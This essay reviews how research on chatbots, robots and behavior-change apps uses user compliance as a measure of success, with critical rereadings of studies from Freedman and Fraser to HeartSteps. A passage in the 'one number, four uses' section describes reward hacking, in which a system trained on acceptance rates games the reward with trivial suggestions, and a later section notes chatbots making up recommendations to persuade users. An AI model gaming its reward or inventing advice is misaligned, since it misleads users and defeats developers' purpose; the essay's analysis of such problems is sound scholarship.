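# User Compliance as a Measure of Success in Human-Agent Interaction

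## What does it mean to measure success by compliance?

In research on chatbots, robots and other computer agents, user compliance means that a person does what the agent asks or suggests when they could have refused. Many researchers and companies treat it as the sign that a design works. In one experiment, a bank's chatbot answers a customer's question about using a debit card abroad, then asks the customer to fill in a questionnaire that takes five to seven minutes. The researchers count how many people agree and judge the version of the chatbot that gets more agreement to be more successful.

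Measuring success by compliance is convenient in an experiment. Compliance is easy to record, and many researchers trust what people do more than what they report about themselves. But a compliance rate doesn't measure how much people benefit from agreeing. A customer who agrees to fill in the bank's questionnaire mainly helps the bank, giving up a few minutes and getting nothing obvious in return. In other studies, the agent asks people to take their medicine or wear a bicycle helmet, and agreeing may benefit them a great deal.

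### Compliance and its neighbors

*Social Influence*, a review of social psychology research on compliance and conformity (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), defines compliance as going along with a request. The request may be explicit, as when someone at the door asks for a donation to charity, or implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning voting. Either way, the person has to recognize that someone is urging them to act. A default setting that a user never notices therefore falls outside the definition, even if it changes what the user does.

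Obedience is a response to rank. The standard example is Stanley Milgram's series of experiments, in which a man in a lab coat ordered participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish obedience from compliance by the source of the requester's authority, linking obedience to a position in a hierarchy and compliance to expertise. But several scholars have pointed out that Milgram's experimenter had both kinds of authority. Both can also be present at work, where an employee who follows the scheduling software because the boss insists on it is mostly obeying the boss.

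Persuasion is the attempt to change someone's beliefs or behavior, and compliance is one possible result. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) describes a computer exhibit at a San Francisco museum where visitors made hypothetical choices about sex and saw how each choice would affect their chances of contracting HIV. The exhibit is persuasion even if no visitor behaves differently afterward.

Adherence means keeping to a recommended action or treatment, usually over time. A patient who tells a health app "yes, I'll start the tablets" has complied once, and if they are still taking the tablets a year later, they have also adhered. Older papers often use "comply" for both.

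Reliance means basing a decision on an agent's advice, as a driver does when taking the exit a navigation app recommends. It is appropriate when people follow good advice and override bad advice, so if a driver follows the app onto a flooded road, the driver has complied fully, but the reliance was inappropriate. Cooperation means that both parties work toward a shared goal, as when a person and a robot carry a table down a staircase, each adjusting to the other. Engagement is only the amount of use, so someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night is highly engaged even if they ignore everything it suggests.

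### How compliance became the measure

Psychologists were measuring compliance long before chatbots existed. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, asked whether granting a small request makes people more willing to grant a large one later, an effect now called foot-in-the-door. Their first experiment involved 156 women in Palo Alto, California, picked at random from the telephone directory. One group answered a few survey questions about household soaps. A second group agreed to answer but was never asked the questions. A third group only heard about the organization and its survey. Three days later the caller rang again and asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. A fourth group received only this large request.

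Of the people who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% agreed to the large request. The figure was 33.3% for those who had only agreed to answer the questions, 27.8% for those who had only heard about the organization, and 22% for those who had no earlier contact.

Even in this early case, the percentage needs careful reading. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close rereading of the 1966 paper, points out that about a third of the women refused the soap questions, and that Freedman and Fraser kept them in the totals. None of those refusers agreed to the home visit, so the rate among women who granted the small request must have been close to 80%. Freedman and Fraser's lower figure is still the fairer one to compare with the 22%, because dropping the refusers leaves only the more agreeable women in one group and everybody in the other.

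The second and more famous experiment has a bigger gap in its reported results. The researchers asked residents for a small favor, such as putting a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window. Two weeks later, other researchers asked them to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard. Of the residents who had been asked to display the small sign, 76% agreed to the big one. The figure was 47% after the other small requests and under 20% with no earlier request. But as Macmillan Learning notes, the paper does not report how many people granted the small favor, so readers cannot tell whether agreeing to it made the difference or whether being asked was enough.

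The foot-in-the-door effect has also been hard to reproduce. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 they found no significant effect in either country, and compliance in general had dropped. They also report that no later study has reproduced an effect as large as the original. A compliance rate therefore depends on the request, the place and the year as much as on the technique, so a rate from one chatbot study may not hold in other settings.

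Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, took the step from human callers to machines. In the seminar talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. A conference paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) gave the idea its lasting name. The best-known result, on politeness, is that people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when they gave the rating on a second computer or on paper. Nass and colleagues concluded that the social rules between people also apply between people and computers, and went on to ask whether users would treat a computer as a teammate.

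Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply these social rules to computers mindlessly. If they are right, designers can use all the techniques people use to influence each other, but a user who complies may have thought very little about whether the request was a good one.

The early results were mostly about how people rated the machine. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tried to change what people did. In the first task, a computer ran what looked like a web search for each of the 76 participants and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In a second, supposedly unrelated task, participants could help a computer build a color palette by comparing colors on the screen for as long as they liked. Half used the same computer as before and half used an identical one.

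People who had received good help completed an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them, compared with 5.9 for an identical computer that had not. They also spent longer helping it, 104 seconds compared with 60, and reported feeling happier. Fogg and Nass also claim that they did better work, citing 4.47 correct answers compared with 3.19. This claim is less convincing, because people who do nearly twice as many comparisons should get more of them right without being any more careful.

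Fogg and Nass end their paper with advice for designers. Users may be more likely to comply with an agent that has helped them before, and in some cases the agent may not need to do any new work. Designers could frame the agent's existing work so that users feel they owe something. That would raise compliance without making users any better off. Fogg and Nass leave the question of when such persuasion is beneficial and ethical to further research and debate.

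A year later Fogg extended this to the whole field studying computers as persuasive technologies, proposing that researchers adopt behavior change as "the test and metric for persuasive computers." He gave three reasons. Behavior is thought to be harder to change than attitudes, behavior change is more useful to people who care about real-world outcomes, and researchers can measure it without self-reports.

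These are good reasons to prefer behavior to opinion, but they don't show that the changed behavior is good for the person. Fogg knew this, and the same paper has a table of who gains and who loses from some questionable designs. One entry is a slot machine with animation and narration that make gambling more compelling. The manufacturer and the casinos gain while the players lose money and time, yet the machine is a success if measured by compliance alone.

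### One number, four uses

Suppose that 60 out of 100 users accept an assistant's suggestion. The meaning of this number depends on how someone plans to use it.

An experimenter uses the compliance rate as an outcome variable to judge whether a design worked. The experimenter compares it with the rate for a plainer design, say 40 out of 100, and publishes the difference. The participants' involvement ends with the study, so any flaw in the measure mostly damages the conclusions.

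A company can treat the 60 percent acceptance rate as a product metric and assign a team to raise it to 65 percent by spring. The managers usually want satisfied or healthier customers rather than acceptance for its own sake. They can't measure satisfaction or health, so they use the acceptance rate as a proxy.

Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, best known in the words "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities. *Goodhart’s Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes it in a glossary for researchers.

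If customers who like a chatbot tend to accept its suggestions, managers can use the acceptance rate to find the better chatbots. But if managers promise the design team a bonus for a higher rate, the team can raise it by improving the suggestions or, much more quickly, by shrinking the "no thanks" button. Shrinking the button makes the rate a less reliable measure of which chatbots are better.

The 60 can also become a reward, the number that developers train a system to increase. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People can't score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a person would give. Reward hacking is Goodhart's law in this setting. The system raises the reward without serving the purpose the reward stood for.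 A writing assistant rewarded for every accepted suggestion might end up proposing only commas that nobody would bother to reject. This can happen without anyone intending it, and designers may never get a chance to object.

Finally, the 60 can be a warning. Safety evaluators want to know whether a model could get people to act against their own interests, such as by handing over a password. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use of AI, and says that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. For these evaluators, 60 is worse than 40, while their company's marketing department could run nearly the same experiment and hope for the higher number. But a test for manipulation also has to examine how the model got its result.

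No one can call a compliance figure good or bad without knowing whose interest the request served, how the agent got the user to comply, and what happened to the user afterwards.

To judge whose interest compliance serves, it helps to ask, as Fogg does, who wanted the behavior to change. It may be the designer, someone who gives the technology to another person, like a mother who gives her son an electronic organizer, or the user, like a dieter who buys a calorie counter. When the dieter complies with the calorie counter, they are at least starting from a goal they chose. Fogg advised the new field to concentrate on technologies whose designers intended to persuade. With behavior change as the metric, that meant measuring how well people did what designers wanted. Compliance can also serve people who are neither designers nor users. Fogg's table includes a system that monitors whether restaurant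 workers wash their hands, which benefits the diners while the workers lose privacy and trust.

How an agent gets users to comply matters even when the request is harmless. Another design in the table is an installer that seems to require registration with the company before the software will run. Many people would register, and a simple count would make the installer look very effective. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, defines persuasion as excluding coercion and deception, so by that definition the installer does not persuade anybody. A compliance count includes coerced and deceived users, so the researcher has to look at the screen users saw to tell how their compliance was obtained.

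The early experiments recorded little about what happened after people complied. Freedman and Fraser reported the percentage of people who agreed to a request, and Fogg and Nass stopped measuring when the color task and its questions were over. That may be enough to study whether a technique works. To find out whether people were better off for having said yes, researchers have to follow up and measure their health, money, regret, or whatever else the request was supposed to affect.

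## How do chatbot and robot experiments measure compliance?

Most chatbot and robot experiments measure compliance by having the agent ask for something and recording how many people say yes, how much of the task they do, or how far they move toward the agent's suggestion. The researchers have to decide what counts as a yes and which participants to include. These decisions can change the result, and in at least one case they may reverse it.

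### The bank chatbot

The bank chatbot that asks customers for feedback comes from an experiment in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021). The experiment tested whether people are more likely to do what a chatbot asks if it talks like a person, and whether the foot-in-the-door technique works for chatbots too. The researchers recruited German participants through Facebook groups and had them all ask the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States.

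The experiment had a 2×2 design. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four versions of the chatbot, which differed in whether the chatbot was humanlike and whether it made a small request first. The humanlike versions greeted the user, introduced themselves as Alex, used "I", asked how the user was and whether they had used a chatbot before, and adapted their replies to the answers. The versions with a small first request asked for a rating of one to five stars after dealing with the debit card. All four versions then asked the user to fill in the longer questionnaire. Users clicked Yes or No, and the compliance rate is the share who clicked Yes. The final analysis covers 153 people.

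| | No small request | Small request first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 63% | 77% |
| Humanlike wording | 84% | 95% |

Both features seem to work, and with the two together, 95% of participants agreed to fill in a feedback questionnaire. But the chat ended as soon as participants clicked an answer, so the 95% counts people who agreed to fill in the questionnaire but never had to do it. Adam and colleagues say that someone still needs to check whether users do what they agreed to do.

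It is also hard to tell what made the humanlike versions work, because they differed from the plain ones in about five ways at once, including the request itself. The humanlike chatbot asked for feedback to help it improve, while the plain one asked for feedback to improve the interaction in general. The small talk may also have added its own foot-in-the-door effect, since a user who has answered "How are you?" and "Have you used a chatbot before?" has already granted two small requests.

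Adam and colleagues explain the effect by social presence, the feeling of being in contact with a person. Participants rated statements such as "There is a sense of human warmth in the interaction with the chatbot" on a seven-point scale, and the humanlike wording raised the ratings by about 1.3 points. Once the analysis accounted for these ratings, the wording had no statistically significant effect of its own, as expected if it works through social presence. But participants gave the ratings after answering the chatbot's request, so those who agreed may have rated it as warmer because they had agreed. The experiment can't distinguish this from the paper's explanation.

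### Who belongs in the total?

Of the 308 people who started the experiment, 32 did not finish. Adam and colleagues then removed 97 who failed at least one of two checks on whether they had noticed the features of their version, 22 who had declined the small request, and four who found the experiment unrealistic. The published rates describe the remaining 153 people, about half of those who started.

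Removing the 22 participants matters most. Adam and colleagues had a reason to do it, since their hypothesis was about people who agree to a small request and carry it out, and earlier studies had done the same. But it made the comparison uneven, because it took the least cooperative people out of the groups that got the small request and left them in the groups that didn't, where there was no small request to identify them. Freedman and Fraser avoided this problem by keeping refusers in their totals.

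The paper doesn't give the sizes of the four groups, so this rough recalculation assumes they were equal. In that case, about 77 people in the analysis got the small request, and 86% of them, or 66 people, agreed to the questionnaire. Adding the 22 decliners back and counting them all as refusals lowers the rate to 66 out of 99, or 67%. The rate among people who never got a small request was 73.5%, so the small request now appears to lower compliance by almost 7 percentage points, whereas the published rates show a gain of 12.5.

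If the groups were instead equal before the 22 left, the rate with the small request is similar, at 64%. The paper's regression output implies that 120 of the 153 people said yes, which fits this second assumption slightly better.

Both figures are lower bounds, because some of the 22 people who wouldn't give a star rating might have agreed to the questionnaire. If all of them had, the rate with the small request would be close to 90%. If seven or eight had, the small request would have made no difference. So the technique helped the bank only if more than about a third of them would have agreed to spend five minutes or more on a questionnaire. That seems unlikely, because none of the women in the soap study who refused the small request agreed to the large one.

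The published 77% and 95% measure how people behave once they have granted a small request, and none of this makes those figures wrong. But a bank deciding whether to add a star rating to its chatbot needs to know how all its customers respond, including those who find the rating annoying and leave.

The effect of humanlike wording is more reliable, because neither group in that comparison received a small request first, so no one was removed for declining it. With humanlike wording, the compliance rate rose from 63% to 84%. Removing the 97 people who failed the checks is still a concern. They make up more than a third of those who finished, and Adam and colleagues don't report how many came from each version. Someone who clicks through a chat without reading it is likely to fail a check and probably also likely to refuse a questionnaire. If one version produced more failures than another,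 removing them would have changed the groups unequally.

### Odds ratios are not ratios of probabilities

The paper's main analysis reports the effects as odds ratios, 2.5 for the small request and just under 4 for humanlike wording. The paper then describes participants who got the humanlike chatbot as "almost four times as likely to comply," which is impossible because four times a compliance rate of 63% would be 252%.

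The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At 63% the odds of a yes are 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7. At 84% they are 0.84 / 0.16, or 5.25. The odds have roughly tripled, but the probability is only a third higher. The figure of almost 4 comes from a regression that combines the versions with and without the small request and adjusts for age, gender and a few attitudes. For the small request with plain wording, the odds doubled while the probability rose from 63% to 77%, an increase of about a fifth.

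When few people comply, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of compliance rates. If a design raises compliance from 1% to 4%, people are four times as likely to comply and the odds ratio is about 4.1. The difference between the two ratios grows as compliance becomes more common. In the bank experiment, most people complied even with the plainest chatbot, so a reader who sees only the odds ratio will think the effect was much larger than the compliance rates in the table show.

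The estimates are also imprecise. Based on the paper's standard errors, the 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios are about 1.0 to 6.2 for the small request and 1.5 to 10.4 for humanlike wording. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the evidence for the small request would be weak even without the problem of the 22 decliners.

Adam and colleagues chose a feedback request because a customer's view of service quality helps predict whether the company will keep that customer, which is a good reason from the company's point of view. They did not ask participants whether the questionnaire seemed worth their time or whether they regretted agreeing. For future studies, they suggest other requests, such as asking customers to sign up for a service or buy one. If those studies used the same measure, a purchase would count as a success whether or not the customer needed what they bought.

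### Robots that ask for favors

In *(Un-)persuasive robots*, Boos, Schauer and colleagues (2024) applied the same ideas to robots in three experiments on whether humanlike cues change the foot-in-the-door effect. Like Adam and colleagues, researchers running any study of this kind have to decide what to do with people who turn down the small request.

Other robot experiments have people do the task, which avoids counting promises they wouldn't keep. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) gave 44 students a short color-naming test and then told them the experiment was over. While a researcher went to get the approval for their course credit, a robotic service table rolled into the room with a tablet displaying a request to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire. Students could stop after every 25 questions. The table was 95 centimeters tall for half the students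 and 132 centimeters for the rest. A researcher in another room drove it with a PlayStation controller.

Similar numbers of students picked up the tablet from the tall robot (15 of 22) and the short one (17 of 22), but they answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. Among humans, by contrast, taller people tend to be more persuasive. Students also reported less discomfort with the short robot, which may be why they answered more questions for it.

 

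The evidence for this result is weak. Faber and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty if height had no effect. That is right at the usual threshold for significance, and the test statistic they give, F(1, 40) = 4.00, corresponds to a p-value slightly above it. Also, only one of their two measures of compliance showed a difference.

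No group in the experiment found the tablet on an ordinary table, so the experiment can compare two robots but can't show how much the students did for a robot and how much they did for the lab that was about to give them credit. The interviews show another limit of the measure. One student stopped because "I had an exam and I had to go back to study," which was probably the right decision but lowered the robot's compliance score.

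*Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* also found an advantage for small robots in experiments with 73 people. The knee-high Nao was more persuasive than the child-sized Pepper, and one robot was more persuasive than a group.

Authority gives less consistent results. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Saunderson and Nejat had a robot suggest answers during memory and attention tasks. Faber and colleagues note that people followed the robot more willingly when it acted as a peer than as an authority figure. But in *Is Two Better than One?* (2018), Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues found that authoritative characters on a screen persuaded people more than peers did. They also found that several characters were more persuasive than a single character, the reverse of the result with Nao and Pepper.

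The two results on authority may not conflict, because "authority" can mean either rank or expertise. Kantharaju and colleagues' authoritative character was a formally dressed, middle-aged film critic who recommended films to people who had no reason to feel bossed around. People may resist a robot supervisor, however, because it has no obvious right to the position.

Kantharaju and colleagues also compared what participants said about persuasion with how their choices changed. Participants preferred characters who spoke to them directly, trusted them more and called them persuasive, but their choices changed most when they watched one character persuade another. This supports Fogg's advice to measure behavior instead of relying on self-reports. Still, the researchers had invented all the films to avoid existing preferences, so participants couldn't watch one to find out whether the recommendation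 was good.

### Robots that make their own arguments

In older experiments, researchers wrote the robot's lines. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, connected a Pepper robot to a large language model, which wrote its arguments during the conversation. Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredients. The robot then argued for a change, and they divided everything again.

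Participants followed 22 of the robot's 36 suggestions, or 61%. They complied most often on food, 9 times out of 12, compared with 7 for lessons and 6 for charities. One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions and later said that it wasn't persuasive at all.

The researchers had instructed the robot to argue for whichever option the person had given the least, even if the person had good reason to give it very little. The 61% therefore measures how well the robot persuaded people and doesn't show whether the second division was better than the first.

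The suggestions were also small, usually 10 francs out of 100, and therefore easy to grant. No control group divided the resources a second time without hearing from the robot, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Vonschallen and colleagues present the study as a pilot and draw no statistical conclusions from it. They found no sign that the robot changed people's general attitudes to the topics.

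A later experiment used the same kind of measure with 113 people and a text chatbot, on decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, report that the chatbot moved people further when it had information about the decision or about the user. The user information included how strongly the person tended to conform. A chatbot could use this to adapt its advice or to push harder on people who give in easily, and researchers could not tell which it had done from the amount of movement.

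Chatbots without information about the decision sometimes made up their recommendations. If a participant moved money toward a made-up recommendation, the persuasion score would rise as much as it would for a sound one.

### When following the robot is the problem

Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, treated compliance as a sign of danger. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The robot pointed the way out, and participants could follow its directions or leave the way they had come in.

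All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. Robinette and colleagues read this as a warning, because people who follow a broken robot in a real fire could die. The count does not show why people followed. Some may have trusted the robot, and others may have trusted the university not to put them in danger.

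Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied robot requests that contradict what a human has told the participant to do. Complying with the robot then means disobeying the human, so a high compliance rate could worry whoever gave the instruction.

Some researchers measure whether people find a robot's behavior acceptable as well as whether they comply. Babel et al. (2024) did this in an online experiment with 335 people, in which a delivery robot asked for priority at an elevator with either a command or an appeal. People accepted the robot less when it gave a command or went in first against their expectations. Measuring only compliance would have missed this reaction, which matters to a building manager who has to deal with complaints.

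### Cooperation as an outcome

In some experiments the agent makes no request, and the researchers measure how often people cooperate with it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Typically, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating score much higher than two who keep defecting.

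Participants played with a human or a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or lied. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. When participants knew they were playing with a bot, this advantage disappeared and did not come back as they saw how cooperatively the bot played.

A cooperation rate is a better measure of benefit than the bank's compliance rate because the game itself awards points, and the person earns more when both players cooperate than when both defect. But a player who keeps cooperating with a defector gets nothing, so researchers have to report the participant's points as well as the cooperation rate.

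Game scores also don't measure whether people object to being deceived. A person might earn more points with a disguised bot and still object to the disguise. Adam and colleagues advise companies to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, arguing that there may be no need to fool them. That is good advice, but their experiment could not test whether disclosure reduces compliance, because all the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that it sometimes can.

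### Can researchers study influence without endorsing it?

Researchers can fairly reply that they are studying how influence works and need not assume it is good. Milgram, for example, measured obedience to orders to give electric shocks without endorsing it. Vonschallen and colleagues argue that preventing manipulation requires knowing how robots persuade people, and the evacuation experiment is useful because it found so much compliance. The share of people who say yes can be the right outcome variable for this kind of research, and studying influence with a harmless questionnaire is safer than studying it with people's savings.

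The reply is weaker when a paper also gives design advice. Adam and colleagues recommend humanlike wording to companies because it increases compliance. Faber and colleagues suggest that making a robot more pleasant and less uncomfortable to be around may be enough to get people to do what it asks. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) collects design features from 54 papers, and the evidence that they work, to help people design persuasive robots. Such a list could be used to design a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine or one that sells them supplements they don't need.

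## How do studies of behavior-change technology measure success?

Studies of behavior-change technology usually count a design as a success when people do more of what it promotes, such as walking, eating vegetables or taking their medication. Few of them check whether anyone became healthier. The researchers assume that the behavior is good for the user, and for many behaviors decades of medical research support that assumption.

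Studies of behavior-change technology have a much better starting point than the bank chatbot did. A smoker who quits because of a website gains a great deal, and the website's builders don't need to prove again that smoking is harmful. Most studies would also be impossible if they had to wait for a health outcome. A trial that counted heart attacks would need thousands of people and several years, while a trial that counted steps would need only wristbands and a few weeks.

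Behavior is a proxy for health, and some behaviors are better proxies than others. Quitting smoking helps almost any smoker who keeps it up. Several robot studies measure whether people drink a glass of water when a robot suggests it, but drinking one does very little for someone who wasn't thirsty.

### Success in the design models

In 1998 Fogg proposed behavior change as the metric for persuasive computers, and in 2009 published a behavior model that designers can use to produce it. In this model, a person acts when they are motivated enough, able to act and prompted, all at the same moment. If a reminder to take a walk fails, the designer can ask whether the person didn't feel like walking, was stuck in a meeting or never saw the message. Success means that the target behavior happens. The model applies equally to an impulse purchase and an evening walk, so designers can't use it to decide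 which is worth promoting.

Harri Oinas-Kukkonen and Marja Harjumaa published the other main model, Persuasive Systems Design, in the same year. It sorts persuasive features into four groups: help with the user's main task (such as a step counter), dialogue (reminders and praise), credibility, and social support. In *12 years of research into behavior change support systems* (2024), Oinas-Kukkonen, Nabwire and colleagues describe the model as still central to the papers at their annual workshop.

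Like Fogg's definition of persuasion, the framework excludes coercion and deception, but its definition of success is looser. *Persuasive Features in Web-Based Alcohol and Smoking Interventions* (Lehto and Oinas-Kukkonen, 2011) states that persuasion succeeds when, for example, an attitude or belief changes "in the desired direction," but doesn't specify who has to desire the change. This hardly matters for a smoker who signs up to quit, because the designer and the user want the same thing, but it matters more for an app that an employer gives its staff.

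Lehto and Oinas-Kukkonen used the framework to review 23 studies of web programs, mostly for smokers, and the results they list reflect very different kinds of success. In one trial with 517 college smokers, 41% of those who got an online magazine with quitting advice and email support reported 30 days without smoking, compared with 23% of the control group. For a study of 2,523 users of smokeless tobacco, they list the finding that people visited an enhanced version of the website more often and stayed longer. This was reasonable to report because the study set out to measure exposure to the program, but more time on the website doesn't necessarily mean that more people quit.

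### What health-robot studies measure

A 2014 review of 95 experiments on persuasive technology sorted their results into fully positive, partially positive, and negative or no effect. "Positive" in such a count means that the technology changed the outcomes its researchers had chosen, which could be psychological as well as behavioral.

In *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote exercise, healthier eating, hand sanitizing and similar habits, and recorded how each study measured its results.

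| Measure | Studies | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported motivation | 20 | 51% |
| Behavior recorded by sensors | 13 | 33% |
| Behavior coded from video | 12 | 31% |
| Self-reported behavior | 8 | 21% |
| Behavior noted by an observer | 4 | 10% |
| Physiological measures | 4 | 10% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies used several measures. (The review prints 47% for motivation, but 20 out of 39 is 51%.)

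Comparing the review's lists of studies for each measure shows that 31 of the 39 studies measured behavior in some form and the other eight measured only motivation. One of the eight asked children to promise to eat a certain number of portions of fruit, then checked whether that number rose after they had talked to the robot. This is the same problem as with the bank chatbot, since making a promise takes no effort at the time. Xu and colleagues also criticize the motivation measures, many of which consist of a single loosely defined question.

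Only one study tracked a health outcome, body mass index. It was a pilot trial with three robot sessions over eight weeks. The other physiological measures were indicators such as heart rate, which can show how hard someone is exercising but does little to predict their later health.

The studies were also short. Fourteen of the 18 lab studies and 11 of the 20 field studies consisted of a single session. People may well do what a robot asks the first time because robots are new to them, and a single session can't separate this novelty effect from lasting persuasion. Xu and colleagues give practical reasons for this: robots break down, their sensors are unreliable, and a robot that watches someone at home for months raises privacy problems.

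Xu and colleagues urge researchers to supplement "compliance-focused evaluations" with measures of harms such as reactance, the resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is threatened. They also suggest studying harsher methods, including fear appeals, and intimate ones, such as a robot telling someone "Your health really matters to me." Researchers who study these methods will especially need to measure harm.

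### From a prompt to better health

For a walking app to improve someone's health, its prompts must get the person to walk, the walks must become a habit, and the habit must lower their blood pressure. Most studies measure whether people walk, and there is less evidence on whether they form a habit or their blood pressure falls.

*Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst et al., 2025) shows how quickly the effect of a prompt can fade. Participants sat on a sofa and played a guessing game with a small robot called Misty. After about ten minutes, Misty announced a five-minute break and asked them to stand up and walk around. The 68 people who were told this would make Misty happy stayed active for an average of 207 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for the 67 who were told that active breaks are good for their health.

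By the usual standard, the emotional appeal was more successful. But both appeals were less effective a week later, when 66 of the participants returned. Average active time fell from 223 to 165 seconds with the emotional appeal and from 174 to 115 seconds with the health reasons. The number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. Xu and colleagues say that they observed one-off actions, not lasting behavior change. They also asked participants whether the robot had threatened their freedom or tried to manipulate them, and the ratings were low for both appeals. Those ratings are reassuring about a five-minute break, but the study didn't test how people would feel about living with the robot.

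Phone-based programs have the same difficulty. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, found that the messages may increase steps but that the effect shrinks with time. Medical Xpress' *Mobile phone app designed to boost physical activity in women shows promise* (2019) describes an app that helped inactive women become more active when combined with an activity tracker and personal counseling, but the app did not seem to be what kept them motivated after the first three months.

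The link from habit to health has better support, at least for walking. *Increasing Lifestyle Walking by 3000 Steps per Day Reduces Blood Pressure* reports a pilot in which sedentary older adults with hypertension lowered their blood pressure during a 20-week program. Researchers can therefore measure a health outcome without waiting for heart attacks. The pilot also gives a rough idea of how much extra walking a program has to produce.

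### HeartSteps, a system that learns from step counts

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive people to walk more, and its developers have been testing and redesigning it for about a decade. The second version uses a measure of behavior as a reward. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm in enough detail to show what counts as success and what is left out.

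Participants have mildly raised blood pressure and wear a Fitbit for 90 days. Five times a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, the algorithm decides whether to send a walking suggestion. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 raises it as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This gives a lot of weight to getting a very inactive person to move a little.

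An algorithm that maximized only this reward would probably send too many messages. Liao and colleagues expected each suggestion to raise step counts in the short term but lower them later, as people got used to the messages or tired of them. Consistent with this, suggestions in the first HeartSteps trial, which followed 37 adults for 42 days, had less effect as the trial went on and less effect on people who had recently received many of them.

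The algorithm therefore keeps a running total of recent suggestions, called the "dosage." At each decision time, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95, then adds 1 if the person has received any suggestion since the last decision time. A single suggestion loses half its weight in a little under three days. If someone got a suggestion every time, their dosage would approach 20.

Every night, the algorithm uses the person's data to update two estimates:

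- **Immediate gain:** how much a suggestion raises the reward over the next half hour, given things like the person's location and current dosage.
- **Delayed cost:** the future reward the algorithm expects if it sends nothing now, minus the future reward it expects if it sends a suggestion. Rewards further in the future count for less.

The algorithm uses the evidence so far to estimate the probability that a suggestion's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, then sends the suggestion with that probability. If the estimate is 60%, for example, the chance of sending is 60%. The researchers kept this chance between 10% and 80% so that the algorithm would keep learning and they could analyze the data properly afterward.

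This is a sensible way to keep an app from sending too many messages, but the algorithm measures burden only as lost future steps. If the messages irritate someone who keeps walking just as much, the measured burden is zero, so the irritation doesn't lead the algorithm to send fewer. The lower limit also means that people who don't benefit from the suggestions still receive some.

Both problems occurred among the first eight pilot participants. One participant walked less after the suggestions began. The algorithm's estimate of the immediate gain for this person fell below zero, but it kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high. Another participant responded very well at first and received many suggestions. This person's response began to weaken around July 10, but the algorithm didn't start to cut back until July 16.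 Liao and colleagues were revising the algorithm to handle both cases.

On average, the eight participants took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than they had in their first week, when they wore the Fitbit but had no app. There was no control group, so some of the increase may have had other causes. Over five decision times a day, the increase adds up to about 625 steps, roughly a fifth of the 3,000 in the blood pressure pilot. People may also have walked more at other times, but the reward doesn't include those steps.

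The reward doesn't include blood pressure either, even though the app was for people with high blood pressure. The copy of a HeartSteps trial registration on the website Syfrah lists steps in the next 30 minutes and steps per day as the main outcomes, and minutes of moderate or vigorous activity as a secondary outcome.

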